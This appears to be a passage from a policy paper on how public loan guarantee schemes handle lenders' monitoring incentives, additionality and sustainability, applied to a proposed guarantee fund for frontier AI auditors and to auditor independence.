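Holmstrom and Tirole regard the treatment of the monitor's own capital as the most important weakness in their model. It fits best when the monitor's owner also does the monitoring, but salaried managers run most banks, and the money they lose belongs to someone else. They suggest that managers enjoy benefits that grow with the funds they control, so losing those funds hurts them too, and report that a version of the model built on this idea gives similar results. Still, a bank's loss may do little to discipline a loan officer who has already collected a bonus and left.

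### How much of a loan a government can guarantee

Holmstrom and Tirole do not calculate a limit for government guarantees, but their condition for monitoring implies one. Let *L* be the loss on a loan if the borrower defaults, *g* the share of that loss that the government pays, and Δ*p* the amount by which monitoring lowers the chance of default. Monitoring costs the lender *c*. It prevents an expected loss of Δ*p × L*, but the lender would have borne only the share 1 − *g* of that loss. The lender therefore monitors only if

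(1 − *g*) × Δ*p* × *L* ≥ *c*,

which means that the guaranteed share can be at most

*g* = 1 − *c*/(Δ*p* × *L*).

Suppose a lender would lose $1 million if a loan defaulted, and $15,000 of monitoring would lower the chance of default from 8% to 3%. Monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $50,000, so it is worth the cost. The table shows what happens as the guaranteed share rises.

| Guaranteed share | Lender's expected saving from monitoring | Does the lender monitor? | Chance of default | Government's expected cost |
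|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | Yes | 3% | $0 |
| 50% | $25,000 | Yes | 3% | $15,000 |
| 70% | $15,000 | Only just | 3% | $21,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | No | 8% | $64,000 |
| 100% | $0 | No | 8% | $80,000 |

The limit on the guarantee is 70%, which leaves the lender with $300,000 of the loss, the same stake the monitor needed in the Holmstrom and Tirole example. Raising the guarantee from 70% to 80% triples the government's expected cost. Most of the increase comes from defaults the lender no longer prevents.

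The limit varies by type of loan. If a default cost $500,000 and monitoring still cost $15,000, the government could guarantee at most 40%. If a default cost $300,000, even a small guarantee would stop the lender from monitoring. This is awkward for governments, which often use guarantees to help small firms, whose loans are small. Monitoring these guaranteed loans would be worthwhile only if the lender had cheaper ways to check small borrowers, such as automated credit scores.

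Rules of thumb from practice are close to the figures in this example. Gozzi and Schmukler cite Levitsky's (1997) advice that lenders should bear at least 30% to 40% of the risk, and never less than 20%. He also thought lenders would have little interest in guarantees that covered less than half of a loan. Many governments guarantee more than he advised. In a survey of 39 public schemes that Gozzi and Schmukler describe, 10 guaranteed up to 100% of a loan. The other 29 had limits that ranged from 33% to 95% and averaged 75%.

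Among other simplifications, the formula assumes that a lender either monitors or doesn't, whereas a real lender can monitor more or less. Suppose that, after the basic checks, the lender could spend another $10,000 to lower the chance of default by 2 more percentage points. This would prevent an expected loss of $20,000, but with a guarantee above 50% the lender would save less than the $10,000 it spent, so it would skip the extra checks. At 70% it would still do the basic ones. A guarantee can therefore make a lender less thorough well before the lender stops monitoring altogether.

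The formula also assumes that the lender cares only about its average loss on this loan. A lender may keep monitoring at a higher guaranteed share if it strongly dislikes risk, fears for its reputation, or has other loans to the same borrower. A lender close to bankruptcy may stop monitoring at a lower share, because it can't lose more than it has left. The formula also assumes that everyone knows how much monitoring lowers the chance of default. If the lender thinks its checks lower that chance by 2 percentage points rather than 5, it won't pay $15,000 for them even at a guaranteed share of 30%.

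Finally, the formula leaves out any penalty for poor monitoring. If the government inspected a sample of loan files and fined lenders that had skipped their checks, it could safely guarantee a larger share of each loan. At a guaranteed share of 80%, monitoring costs the lender in the example $5,000 more than it saves. A one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 fine would make up the difference, if an inspector could recognize poor work. Governments could also charge higher fees to lenders with many defaults, but only five of the 39 schemes in the survey did so. They could instead choose the borrowers themselves, but Gozzi and Schmukler report that schemes in which the government does this typically lose more on their loans, possibly because lenders have more experience and stronger incentives.

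### Why missing information does not justify a public guarantee

A government guarantee might help when lenders turn good borrowers away because they can't identify them. In Mankiw's (1986) model, a planner concerned only with economic efficiency would often endorse government credit programs. Anginer, de la Torre and Ize (2011), in the World Bank paper *Risk Absorption by the State*, reply that the government usually can't identify good borrowers either.

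Mankiw uses the example of student loans. The lender knows roughly how many students will fail to repay but not which ones. It charges all of them more to cover the loss, so some honest students decide not to borrow. Suppose 100 students borrow $10,000 each, ten never repay, and the lender has no other costs. To recover its $1 million, the lender must collect about $11,111 from each of the other 90.

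If the government guarantees these loans and charges the lender a fee equal to the expected loss, $1,000 per loan, the lender passes the fee on and the students still pay $11,111. If the guarantee is free, the lender asks for only $10,000, but taxpayers owe the government $100,000. If the 90 honest students pay this tax, each owes $1,111 and again pays $11,111 in total. The government could make them better off by taxing only the students who defaulted. But Anginer and colleagues argue that if the government can collect from those students, it should help lenders do the same by improving the courts.

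Much of the disagreement is about how to judge success. Anginer and colleagues approve of a guarantee only if nobody is worse off after paying for it. Some economists add up everyone's gains and losses. Anginer and colleagues acknowledge that several of these economists' studies find that guarantees help, though others do not. A government willing to make some taxpayers worse off for a larger total gain therefore has a better case for a guarantee than Anginer and colleagues' argument suggests. It still needs to show that lenders are lending too little, because the same lack of information can lead them to lend too much.

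In their view, benefits to third parties don't justify a guarantee either. Lending to future primary school teachers may benefit other students, since better schooling raises what everyone can later earn, but a lender has no reason to consider that benefit. A government could instead subsidize the interest rate on those loans, which encourages the same lending as a subsidized guarantee but leaves the lender with the whole loss if a student defaults.

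Their case for a public guarantee begins with the lender's dislike of risk. A lender needs a large stake to do its work as a monitor, and it will charge extra for holding that much risk. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that governments have an advantage in bearing risk because they can spread a loss across all taxpayers. If 30,000 people shared a $300,000 loss, each would lose $10 and hardly notice.

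A private guarantor could in principle do the same by selling its risk in small pieces to many investors. It would first have to make sure that the lender kept monitoring, and investors would then want proof that the guarantor was checking the lender. The guarantor might hire a rating agency to provide that proof, but someone would have to check the agency too. Anginer and colleagues call this chain a monitoring pyramid. A public guarantor faces the same chain and is probably no better at checking, so hidden information and a dislike of risk still don't give the government an advantage.

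The government has an advantage when small investors don't take part. Someone who would hold $10 of the risk has little reason to study the guarantee or help organize a market for it, even if everyone would benefit from such a market. Taxation includes all these people automatically. Anginer and colleagues therefore see the government's ability to solve this collective action problem as the main justification for a public guarantee.

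In a country with undeveloped financial markets, this justifies a temporary guarantee, until private funds can gather enough small investors. A permanent guarantee may make sense where there is a small chance of a loss so large that even a mature market may be unable to spread it widely enough, or where a loss would hit everyone at once. Spreading a loss of the second kind doesn't remove it, but a guarantee can stop people from making it worse. Deposit insurance, for example, can prevent a bank run because depositors no longer need to withdraw their money before others do.

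Anginer and colleagues claim that governments have no advantage with information, with one possible exception. A lender may not want to show a client's confidential records to a private guarantor that could leak them, and a public guarantor might be more trustworthy. They expect this advantage to fade as financial markets mature and more information becomes public.

Anginer and colleagues argue that the government's advantage is greatest for rare, poorly understood losses, yet most existing public schemes cover limited, recurring losses on loans to groups such as small businesses. They explain this partly by politics, because help for small firms is popular and relief for banks is not. But rare losses are also the hardest to price, and a government that charges too little for covering them ends up subsidizing risky lending.

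### What happened when governments guaranteed whole loans

From October 1998 to March 2001, Japan's Special Credit Guarantee Program covered 100% of the loans it guaranteed, so lenders kept none of the loss. Most small businesses were eligible. The program guaranteed about 30 trillion yen of loans, roughly 10% of all lending to small and medium-sized firms, according to *Effectiveness of Credit Guarantees in the Japanese Loan Market* (Uesugi, Sakai and Yamashiro, 2006).

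The same three economists later compared firms that used the program with firms that did not, in *The Effectiveness of Public Credit Guarantees in the Japanese Loan Market* (2010). Participants could borrow more, but the increase lasted only a few years if their bank was short of capital. Their performance also later worsened relative to that of other firms, except among participants that owned much more than they owed.

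That exception fits the theory well. A firm with a lot of its own money at stake has less reason to gamble with a loan, whoever guarantees it. A guarantee replaces collateral for the lender, but the borrower has pledged nothing extra that it would lose by defaulting.

The Japanese results are weaker evidence about lenders. The study measured how borrowers fared, and participants may have done worse because banks stopped checking them or because struggling firms were the keenest to join. Either would be a reason to be wary of full guarantees, but the first would call for making banks keep more of the loss, so that they have more reason to check borrowers, and the second for stricter eligibility rules, to keep out firms that were already failing. The program also offered full cover to every lender, so we can't tell from its results whether 80% or 70% cover would have worked better.

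However, *Banks Lending Behavior under the Zero Zero Loan Policy*, a more recent study based at the University of Tokyo, found no moral hazard in how banks made "zero-zero" loans in Japan during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government supported these loans, which required no interest or collateral from small firms and came with 100% guarantees.

This result need not contradict the formula, because a bank may have other money at stake. Suppose a bank makes a fully guaranteed loan of $1 million to a firm that already owes it $300,000 without a guarantee. If $15,000 of monitoring lowers the chance that the firm defaults on both loans by 5 percentage points, the bank saves $15,000 on average on the older loan, which just covers the cost of monitoring. A bank with no other ties to the firm would not have this reason to monitor. The bank could also protect itself by having the firm use the new loan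 to pay off the old one, which would shift the whole risk to the government. A guarantor that relies on the bank's other loans to motivate monitoring should therefore forbid the firm from using the new loan this way.

During the pandemic, the UK government guaranteed 100% of each loan under the Bounce Back Loan Scheme (BBLS) and 80% under the Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme (CBILS). Lenders provided £76.85 billion in total through these two schemes and one for larger companies. The government-owned British Business Bank, which administered the schemes, reported this total in its *Module 9 Opening Submissions* (2025) to the official Covid-19 inquiry.

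Bounce Back loans made up £46.48 billion of the lending. By June 2025, the government had paid out on 25.77% of these loans by number, and another 5.21% were in arrears or default, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *COVID-19 loan guarantee schemes repayment data* (2025). Borrowers had fully repaid 16.08% and were on schedule with 52.00%. Lenders had flagged £1.88 billion as suspected fraud, about 4% of the money lent.

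The preprint *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) compares BBLS and CBILS using 1,006,579 loans to limited companies. The odds that a lender classified a loan as fraudulent were about 160 times higher under BBLS than under CBILS. For example, if lenders had classified one CBILS loan in 5,000 as fraudulent, they would have classified about 3% of BBLS loans that way. BBLS borrowers also defaulted 37% sooner.

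The guaranteed share does not account for this whole gap. BBLS borrowers certified their own eligibility, and lenders did very little to verify their claims. The government wanted money to reach small firms quickly, so it changed the checks and the guarantee together. With checks this light, even a lender bearing 20% of the loss would have caught few frauds. Borrowers were also not assigned to the schemes at random, and a dishonest one had a strong reason to pick the scheme with fewer checks.

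A third scheme, the Recovery Loan Scheme, opened in 2021 and covered at most 80% of a loan. By December 2025, the government had paid claims on 25.00% of the scheme's loans by number, according to the British Business Bank, almost the same proportion as for BBLS six months earlier. This suggests that keeping a fifth of the loss did not by itself protect lenders from frequent defaults. The similar rates don't show that the guaranteed share was irrelevant, though, because the Recovery Loan Scheme's loans averaged about £216,000 and were made later in the pandemic.

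The fraud figures also depend on how hard lenders looked. Wilson and Kacer examined a group of plainly ineligible loans, such as those to companies that had dissolved before the pandemic. The main banks classified 14% of the defaults in this group as fraud, while challenger banks, their newer competitors, classified 1.4%. Challenger banks had also turned away 22% of such applicants, compared with 28% at the main banks. Systems, staff or concern for reputation might explain these differences, but the guaranteed share cannot, because both kinds of bank could use the same guarantees.

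A lender that recovers all its money whether or not a default was fraudulent gains little by investigating. Full cover may therefore have led lenders to report less fraud as well as do less to prevent it, in which case the official figure is too low. To measure the effect of the guaranteed share alone, a government would have to guarantee different shares of similar loans for similar lenders, require the same checks on borrowers, and have someone other than the lender decide which defaults were fraudulent.

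## Additionality and sustainability

Additionality is whatever would not have happened without the scheme, which for frontier AI means more audits or more thorough ones. Sustainability is the scheme's ability to meet its claims and running costs from fees and returns, without new public money. A loan guarantee can waste public money because lenders might have made the same loans without it, even if it leaves them with enough at stake to check their borrowers. A guarantee can also lead to thousands of new loans and then run out of cash. Governments usually want both additionality and sustainability, but choices about whom to cover and what to charge often improve one at the expense of the other.

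### How to measure the two aims

In *Evaluating Publicly Supported Credit Guarantee Programmes for SMEs*, a review for the OECD, Schich, Cariboni and colleagues (2017) divide additionality into two kinds. Financial additionality is extra credit for small firms, or credit on better terms. Economic additionality is the effect of that credit, such as new jobs or higher sales. A scheme can achieve the first without the second if firms borrow more but use the money badly.

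Measuring either kind requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the scheme. The cheapest way to get one is to ask the borrowers. Schich's *Evaluating publicly supported credit guarantee programmes for SMEs*, a later chapter on the OECD's work, reports financial additionality of 63% in a survey of firms that used the UK's Enterprise Finance Guarantee. The other 37% said they could have borrowed without the guarantee on terms at least as good. Whatever the scheme spent on them was deadweight, meaning it paid for something that would have happened anyway. But borrowers can only guess what a bank would have decided, and those who hope to use the scheme again have a reason to call it essential.

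Comparing borrowers with similar firms that had no guarantee gives better evidence. When the British evaluators did this, they found that borrowers' sales grew 7.3% a year faster and their employment 6.6% a year faster. They put the economic benefits of three years of loans at £415 million and the costs at £82 million. But this comparison accounts only for differences that evaluators can observe. If banks offered guaranteed loans to the firms with the best managers, some of the faster growth was due to better management rather than the guarantee.

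A guaranteed firm may also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which economists call displacement. In the World Bank brief *Are Public Credit Guarantees Worth the Hype?*, Abraham and Schmukler (2017) warn that guaranteed firms could grow faster this way without affecting overall growth. The British evaluators tried to exclude displacement from their estimate of the benefits.

In a scheme for AI auditors, extra or deeper audits would correspond to financial additionality, and the harm they prevented would correspond to economic additionality. A hundred extra but superficial audits would count as financial additionality while preventing little harm. Serious harm from AI is too rare for an evaluator to measure how much of it audits prevented, but the evaluator could count the weaknesses that auditors found and developers fixed, excluding those the developers already knew about and planned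 to fix.

### Why the aims pull apart

A scheme could back only loans to firms with long records and plenty of collateral. Few of these firms would default, so modest fees would cover the claims, but banks would have made nearly all the loans anyway. If the scheme instead backed firms that every bank had turned away, each loan would be additional. But many of those banks would have had good reasons to refuse, and the claims could easily exceed any fee the firms could pay.

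In 2005, SOFARIS, a French guarantee agency in which the state holds half the votes, made €22 million on its fund for established firms and lost €24 million on its fund for new firms, according to Lelarge, Sraer and Thesmar (2010), in *Entrepreneurship and Credit Constraints*. All of its funds together made €11 million, so SOFARIS was sustainable by the usual definition. Lelarge and colleagues still count a public subsidy of €42 million. They assume that private banks and insurers earn a 15% return, at which the funds' €354 million of capital would have made about €53 million instead of €11 million.

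The two aims don't always conflict. A bank may refuse a sound borrower because regulation makes unsecured loans expensive, or because it would have to spend money learning about an unfamiliar industry. A guarantee could then lead to new loans, nearly all of which are repaid. So before a government designs a scheme, it needs to know why lenders are refusing to lend.

A backstop also needs honest accounts, because the cost of a guarantee is easy to hide. Honohan (2010), in *Partial credit guarantees*, suggests that guarantees may attract short-sighted politicians mainly because their true cost is easy to understate at the outset. Unlike a grant, a guarantee may cost nothing until a borrower defaults. The IMF (1999) called such promises a hidden subsidy and warned that they may cost more in the long run than open support. Honohan reports that the fiscal cost of existing schemes has varied widely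 between countries and that some have paid a high subsidy per dollar. Default rates also vary. Abraham and Schmukler cite 2014 figures in which the median public scheme had a default rate of 17.1% in Africa and 1.2% in Asia.

A hypothetical fund for AI auditors shows how the cost could stay hidden. The fund pays half of any claim against an auditor and charges $30,000 for each engagement, a contract to audit one developer. On average, an engagement costs the fund $100,000 in claims and $20,000 in administration. With 100 engagements, the fund collects $3 million in its first year and spends $2 million on administration. If no claims have arrived by then, it reports a $1 million surplus, even though it has taken on $10 million in expected claims.

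The fund could charge too little for years and still look sustainable. Suppose the $100,000 average comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance that an engagement costs the fund $100 million. If claims are independent and 100 engagements join each year, the fund has a 61% chance of paying no claims in its first five years, despite an expected loss of $9 million a year. Honohan recommends realistic pricing, verified by consistent and transparent accounting. Such accounting would require the fund to record an expected loss of $90,000 as soon as each engagement joins.

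A guarantee fund can also lose money while the government gains overall. In *The Labor Market Effects of Loan Guarantee Programs*, Barrot, Martin and colleagues (2019) studied French guarantees during the 2008 financial crisis by comparing areas on either side of regional borders. The guarantees improved workers' employment and earnings but slowed their movement to more productive firms. Sauvagnat, one of the economists, reports in a summary of the research that the program raised the government's net revenue by saving on unemployment benefits. A fund for AI auditors might likewise be worth its losses if the audits prevented enough harm, but that benefit would be much harder for a government to estimate than savings on unemployment benefits.

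### What guarantees changed in France and Chile

SOFARIS originally backed firms in manufacturing and business services. In 1995 the French government opened the scheme to other industries, including construction, retail, transport and hotels. Lelarge and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, comparing new firms in the newly eligible industries with new firms in industries that had always been eligible, before and after 1995. Their data covered 207,214 firms, of which 1,362 had received a guaranteed loan.

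Guaranteed firms borrowed more and grew faster. Lelarge and colleagues estimate that a guarantee created about 0.65 extra jobs per firm in the short run. But it also raised a firm's chance of bankruptcy by 15 to 17 percentage points in simple comparisons, and by 29 points in the model that used the natural experiment. About 24% of all firms in the data eventually went bankrupt. Guarantees had this effect possibly because banks could not ask owners for personal guarantees on these loans, so owners had less to lose from taking risks. Guaranteed firms might also have been more likely to file for bankruptcy instead of closing without filing.

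The scheme made new firms larger, but Lelarge and colleagues found no increase in the number of firms. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. A guarantee for AI auditors might likewise help existing auditors grow without attracting new ones.

French borrowers paid a fee of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points on top of their interest rate. Lelarge and colleagues argue that the fee was high enough to deter firms that could borrow without help, but low enough that some firms that needed help still joined. They found similar effects on borrowing from simple comparisons and from the natural experiment, which suggests that the scheme did not mainly attract firms with unusually good or bad prospects. For employment growth over two years, however, the estimate from the natural experiment was at least twice as large as the one from simple comparisons, so the evidence that the fee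 selected the right firms is mixed.

Chile's Fogape, a state fund that guarantees loans to small firms, auctions its guarantees instead of offering every bank the same cover. Each bank bids the share of its loans it wants guaranteed, and the banks that ask for the smallest share win. For long-term loans, the maximum share was 80%, and competition had reduced winning bids from about 80% to about 60% by the time Benavente, Galetovic and Sanhueza (2006) studied the scheme in *Fogape*.

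Fogape seemed sustainable. In late 2005 its loans had a default rate of 1.05%, compared with 1.01% for Chilean banks as a whole, and its commissions roughly covered the guarantees it had paid since 2000. Fogape did not check borrowers itself, but it could exclude a bank from future auctions if too many of its guaranteed loans defaulted. Benavente and colleagues credit this threat with making banks evaluate borrowers as if the banks bore the full cost of bad loans.

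The evidence on additionality is weaker. A survey of 700 borrowers compared firms whose banks joined Fogape early with firms whose banks joined later, and found that access to the scheme raised the probability of getting credit by 14 percentage points. The banks that joined early may have been keener to lend to small firms anyway, in which case this figure is too high. In the Santiago region, 82% of the early participants had received loans before the program started. Only 40% of them thought they had received their Fogape loan because of the guarantee, compared with 63% of the region's later participants.

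Benavente and colleagues argue that the auction itself reduced additionality. In their model, regulation makes unsecured lending expensive for banks, so they turn away some good borrowers who lack collateral. A bank with a limited supply of guarantees can use them for these borrowers or for customers it would have served anyway. Suppose two borrowers each want $100,000 and have a 10% chance of default. The bank expects to gain $15,000 from either loan, before a regulatory cost of 20% of any part not covered by collateral or a guarantee. One has no collateral. The other has $50,000 of collateral and can bargain for $2,000 of the gain because other banks would lend to it.

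| | No collateral | $50,000 of collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's expected profit without a guarantee | −$5,000, so it refuses | $3,000 |
| Extra profit from a 25% guarantee | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Extra profit from a 100% guarantee | $25,000 | $20,000 |

With a 25% guarantee, the bank gains more by covering a borrower it would have served anyway than by covering a new one. It prefers the new borrower only when the guarantee is large enough to remove most of the cost of regulation. An auction that lowers the guaranteed share therefore encourages banks to cover customers who don't need a guarantee. Benavente and colleagues recommend fixing a high guaranteed share and letting banks bid on the price of the guarantee. They also recommend keeping the fund small, because once it has reached the good borrowers whom banks had excluded, any extra guarantees go to customers who could already borrow.

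This result differs from the earlier finding that a lender must keep a substantial share of the loss to have a reason to monitor, because the two models make different assumptions about information. In the Chilean model, banks already know which borrowers are good, so they need no reward for finding out. AI auditors are hired to gather that kind of information, and nearly full cover would remove much of their financial reason to investigate thoroughly. A scheme for them would have to prevent deadweight in some other way, for example by covering only audits that go beyond what the law requires or audits of developers that have never been audited.

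### How governments evaluate their schemes

Governments rarely check whether their guarantee schemes are sustainable. Schich and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of these schemes, most of them by academics. Nineteen measured financial additionality and 13 measured economic additionality, but only three assessed sustainability. None used a fully randomized experiment, in which firms receive guarantees at random.

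The OECD and the European Commission also asked governments how they evaluate their own schemes and received 32 responses from 23 countries. Of the 23 evaluations for which Schich reports an overall result, 14 were positive and nine were mixed but mostly positive. More than half of the survey responses described a counterfactual, and governments used 15 of the 23 evaluations to decide how to run their schemes.

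These schemes may all have worked well, but the results warrant some suspicion because agencies that run schemes have a reason to report success, and governments may be slower to publish or submit bad results. However, the five self-evaluations in this survey were no more favorable than the rest. Three were mixed but mostly positive, and two were positive.

Schich recommends also collecting data on unsuccessful applicants, so that evaluators have a comparison group. A fund for AI auditors should do the same from the start. It should also ask developers and auditors to record which audits they have planned, and how thorough these will be, before they learn whether the fund will cover them. They might understate their plans to qualify, so the fund should check those plans against budgets and existing contracts. With so few frontier developers, statistical comparisons would be unreliable, and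 an evaluator would probably learn more by studying each case closely.

### More audits, deeper audits or more auditors

A guarantee for auditors could increase the number of audits, their depth or the number of firms able to do them. The law largely determines which of these is possible. In California, where hiring an IVO is voluntary, cheaper or more widely available audits might persuade more developers to have one. In Illinois, developers covered by the law will have to hire an auditor every year from 2028, with or without a guarantee. A guarantee could still lead to audits there before 2028 or of companies below the revenue threshold. It could also help if there were too few willing auditors for every developer to comply.

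A fund that covered every audit Illinois already requires could sign up every auditor without adding any audits. To make a difference, it would have to make audits more thorough, for example by covering auditors only if their audits met the standard for AAL-2, one level above today's best practice. The additionality would then be the difference between that audit and the one the developer would otherwise have bought. Without such a condition, cover could even make audits less thorough.

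More auditors would help if a shortage was raising prices or delaying audits. But a new auditor that hired its staff from METR or the UK AI Security Institute would add little to total testing, because it would mostly displace testing those organizations already do. Having more auditors to choose from could also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one, as Weil fears.

The case for a backstop assumes that fear of claims deters auditors. Most third-party assessors of AI lack access to non-public information, and Illinois's civil penalties apply to developers. If auditors mainly lack access, skilled staff or willing clients, covering their claims will add few audits at any price. A government could check by asking auditors which contracts they have turned down and why. If liability is seldom the reason, the money would do more good as grants for training and secure facilities.

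### How a higher fee can raise the cost of each extra audit

The hypothetical fund that charges $30,000 loses $90,000 on each engagement, so covering 100 engagements costs the public $9 million. If 70 of them would have gone ahead without the fund, the public pays $300,000 for each of the 30 additional audits.

A finance ministry might want the fund to break even. The fund could do this by charging its average cost of $120,000 per engagement, but it would lose money if only the 40 riskiest engagements stayed. Those cost it $170,000 each, with $150,000 in claims and $20,000 in administration. Suppose only five of the 40 are additional.

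| | $30,000 fee | $120,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements that join | 100 | 40 |
| Average cost to the fund | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Average loss after the fee | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Total public cost | $9 million | $2 million |
| Additional audits | 30 | 5 |
| Public cost of each additional audit | $300,000 | $400,000 |

The higher fee fails because of adverse selection. The 60 engagements that leave would have cost the fund an average of about $67,000 each in claims, so their auditors had little reason to pay $120,000 for cover. The 40 that stay are those for which $120,000 is a bargain. If the fund raised its fee again, to $170,000, the safest of these would probably leave too, and the average cost of claims would rise again.

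Auditors with few assets have another reason to leave the fund. If a claim would bankrupt an auditor without cover, much of the fund's payment would benefit claimants and relatively little would protect the auditor. It might therefore refuse to pay $120,000 for cover that would pay out $150,000 on average. A state that wanted to protect these claimants would have to subsidize the cover or make it compulsory.

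The higher fee cuts the fund's annual loss from $9 million to $2 million, but it also cuts the number of additional audits from 30 to five. The lower fee therefore buys 25 more additional audits for another $7 million, or $280,000 each. Whether that is a good price depends on how much harm an audit prevents and on the alternatives. If the state could commission an equally thorough audit directly for $200,000, it should do that instead.

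These numbers are invented, and a higher fee could have the opposite effect. Lelarge and colleagues argue that in France the fee mainly put off firms that didn't need help. If a $120,000 fee mainly put off audits among the 70 that would have happened anyway, each additional audit would cost less. The result depends on which developers value the cover most. A developer whose auditor can't work without cover may pay a high fee for it, but so may a developer that knows its system is dangerous.

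### Risk-based fees, auctions and expiry dates

The fund could charge for each engagement according to its risk. If it could tell the 60 safer engagements from the 40 riskier ones, it would charge about $87,000 for each safer engagement and $170,000 for each riskier one, including administration. It would then break even on each group however many joined, and safer auditors would no longer subsidize riskier ones. An auditor that moved into the safer group would save about $83,000 per engagement, which would restore some of its incentive to be careful.

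Risk-based fees would not necessarily produce many extra audits. Suppose 70 engagements joined at these prices, 12 of them additional. The public would pay nothing for those 12. Returning to the flat $30,000 fee would raise the number of additional audits to 30, but the extra 18 would cost $9 million, or $500,000 each. The government could then decide openly whether they were worth it.

Estimating the risk would be harder, because the fund would have no long record of claims against AI auditors. It would have to rely on signs such as the assurance level, the developer's past incidents and the results of back-checks. Some audits would be risky however careful the auditor was, because the system was unusually capable. The public may need those audits most, and a risk-based fee would make them the most expensive. The fund could charge the full fee, and the state could pay part of it as a separate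 subsidy for audits the state particularly wanted. The subsidy would then appear in the budget, as Honohan's advice on transparent accounting implies it should.

An auction could reveal how much subsidy each auditor needs. The state might specify an AAL-2 audit of a developer that has never had one, set a fixed guaranteed share, and ask auditors to bid the additional payment they would require. If the bids were $100,000, $220,000 and $450,000, a state that valued each audit at $300,000 would accept the first two. Unlike Chile's auction, this one would not push down the guaranteed share, and its eligibility rule would exclude most audits that were already taking place. A developer could still qualify by delaying an audit it had already planned. Competition might also be weak, because the market for frontier AI audits may have only a few capable bidders, whereas Fogape had 16 participating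 institutions.

An expiry date limits how long the state pays for audits that might no longer need its help. One argument for subsidizing lenders' cover is that they need time to learn about unfamiliar borrowers. Abraham and Schmukler point out that this justifies only a temporary scheme, because lenders that have learned enough should be able to lend without the subsidy. The same would apply to auditors and insurers learning how often AI audits go wrong.

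That learning may not happen. A United Nations review of farm lending, summarized by the microfinance publication MicroCapital, includes a guarantee in Rwanda that covered 40% of losses on loan principal. The Bank of Kigali lent $1.7 million under it, but an outside evaluator found that the program had not changed how banks generally lent to agriculture. Local banks remained reluctant to lend to farming businesses, especially without a guarantee.

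The value of an expiry date therefore depends on how many additional audits continue after support ends. If the fund with the $30,000 fee ran for five years, it would cost $45 million and produce 150 additional audits. If no additional audits took place afterward, each would have cost $300,000. If ten a year continued without support for another five years, the total would rise to 200 and the cost of each would fall to $225,000. The government should therefore keep counting audits after the scheme closes.

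The scheme's end date should apply only to new engagements, with existing cover remaining in force. Claims may arrive years after an audit, and auditors would value the cover much less if it ended on that date. The fund would have to keep enough money to pay these late claims. The end date must also be far enough away for auditors to recover the cost of new staff and facilities, or the scheme will attract few new firms. A government could set a five-year limit and require an independent evaluation in the fourth year, with the scheme closing unless lawmakers voted to renew it. Auditors and developers who wanted to keep the subsidy would then have to argue publicly for more government money.

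## Making auditors bear the cost of a wrong opinion

A fund can pay for more audits without making any auditor more careful. How hard an auditor looks and whether it reports what it finds depend on what it gains from a clean opinion and what it loses from a wrong one. An auditor that gives a clean opinion usually keeps the client. It can lose its reputation, license or money if the opinion is wrong, but only if someone discovers the mistake.

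### Future fees and reputation

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that a good auditor must be likely both to discover a problem and to report it. An auditor that already knows a client's business can earn more from that client than a new auditor could, which gives it a reason to stay quiet about problems to protect its future profits. But it may lose other clients if its silence is discovered. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms, which have more clients to lose, to be more trustworthy than small ones.

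Suppose each client is worth $500,000 in future profit, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. If the auditor stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and drives the others away. For an auditor with 19 other clients, staying quiet has an expected loss of $950,000, which is more than the $500,000 it would save, so it reports the problem. With four other clients, the expected loss is only $200,000. Reporting is the more profitable choice only if the auditor has more than ten other clients.

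In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. There are few frontier AI developers, so their auditors will struggle to stay below that threshold. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit, though auditors could also reduce their dependence on each developer by taking clients elsewhere in the AI industry.

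An AI auditor also needs its client's permission to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead assessors to soften their criticism. The bans in Illinois and California on fees that depend on the result do not remove this pressure, because the auditor could still lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report.

### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued bonds usually chose and paid the agency. A bank turning mortgages into bonds could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and pay only the one whose rating it used. A strict agency could therefore lose the fee for a deal it had already examined. The agencies later cut many of their top ratings on these bonds to junk.

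*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit-rating agencies' incentives. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these bonds more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, so the agency evidently had the skill to rate the bonds better. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

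In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. An agency would no longer lose its fee for being strict, but the bank still decided which agency to approach next time. Lawmakers have been reluctant to go further. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that rule out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

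### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger reform with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor measured pollution in three seasons and reported to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate and have its reports on other factories voided.

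The system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

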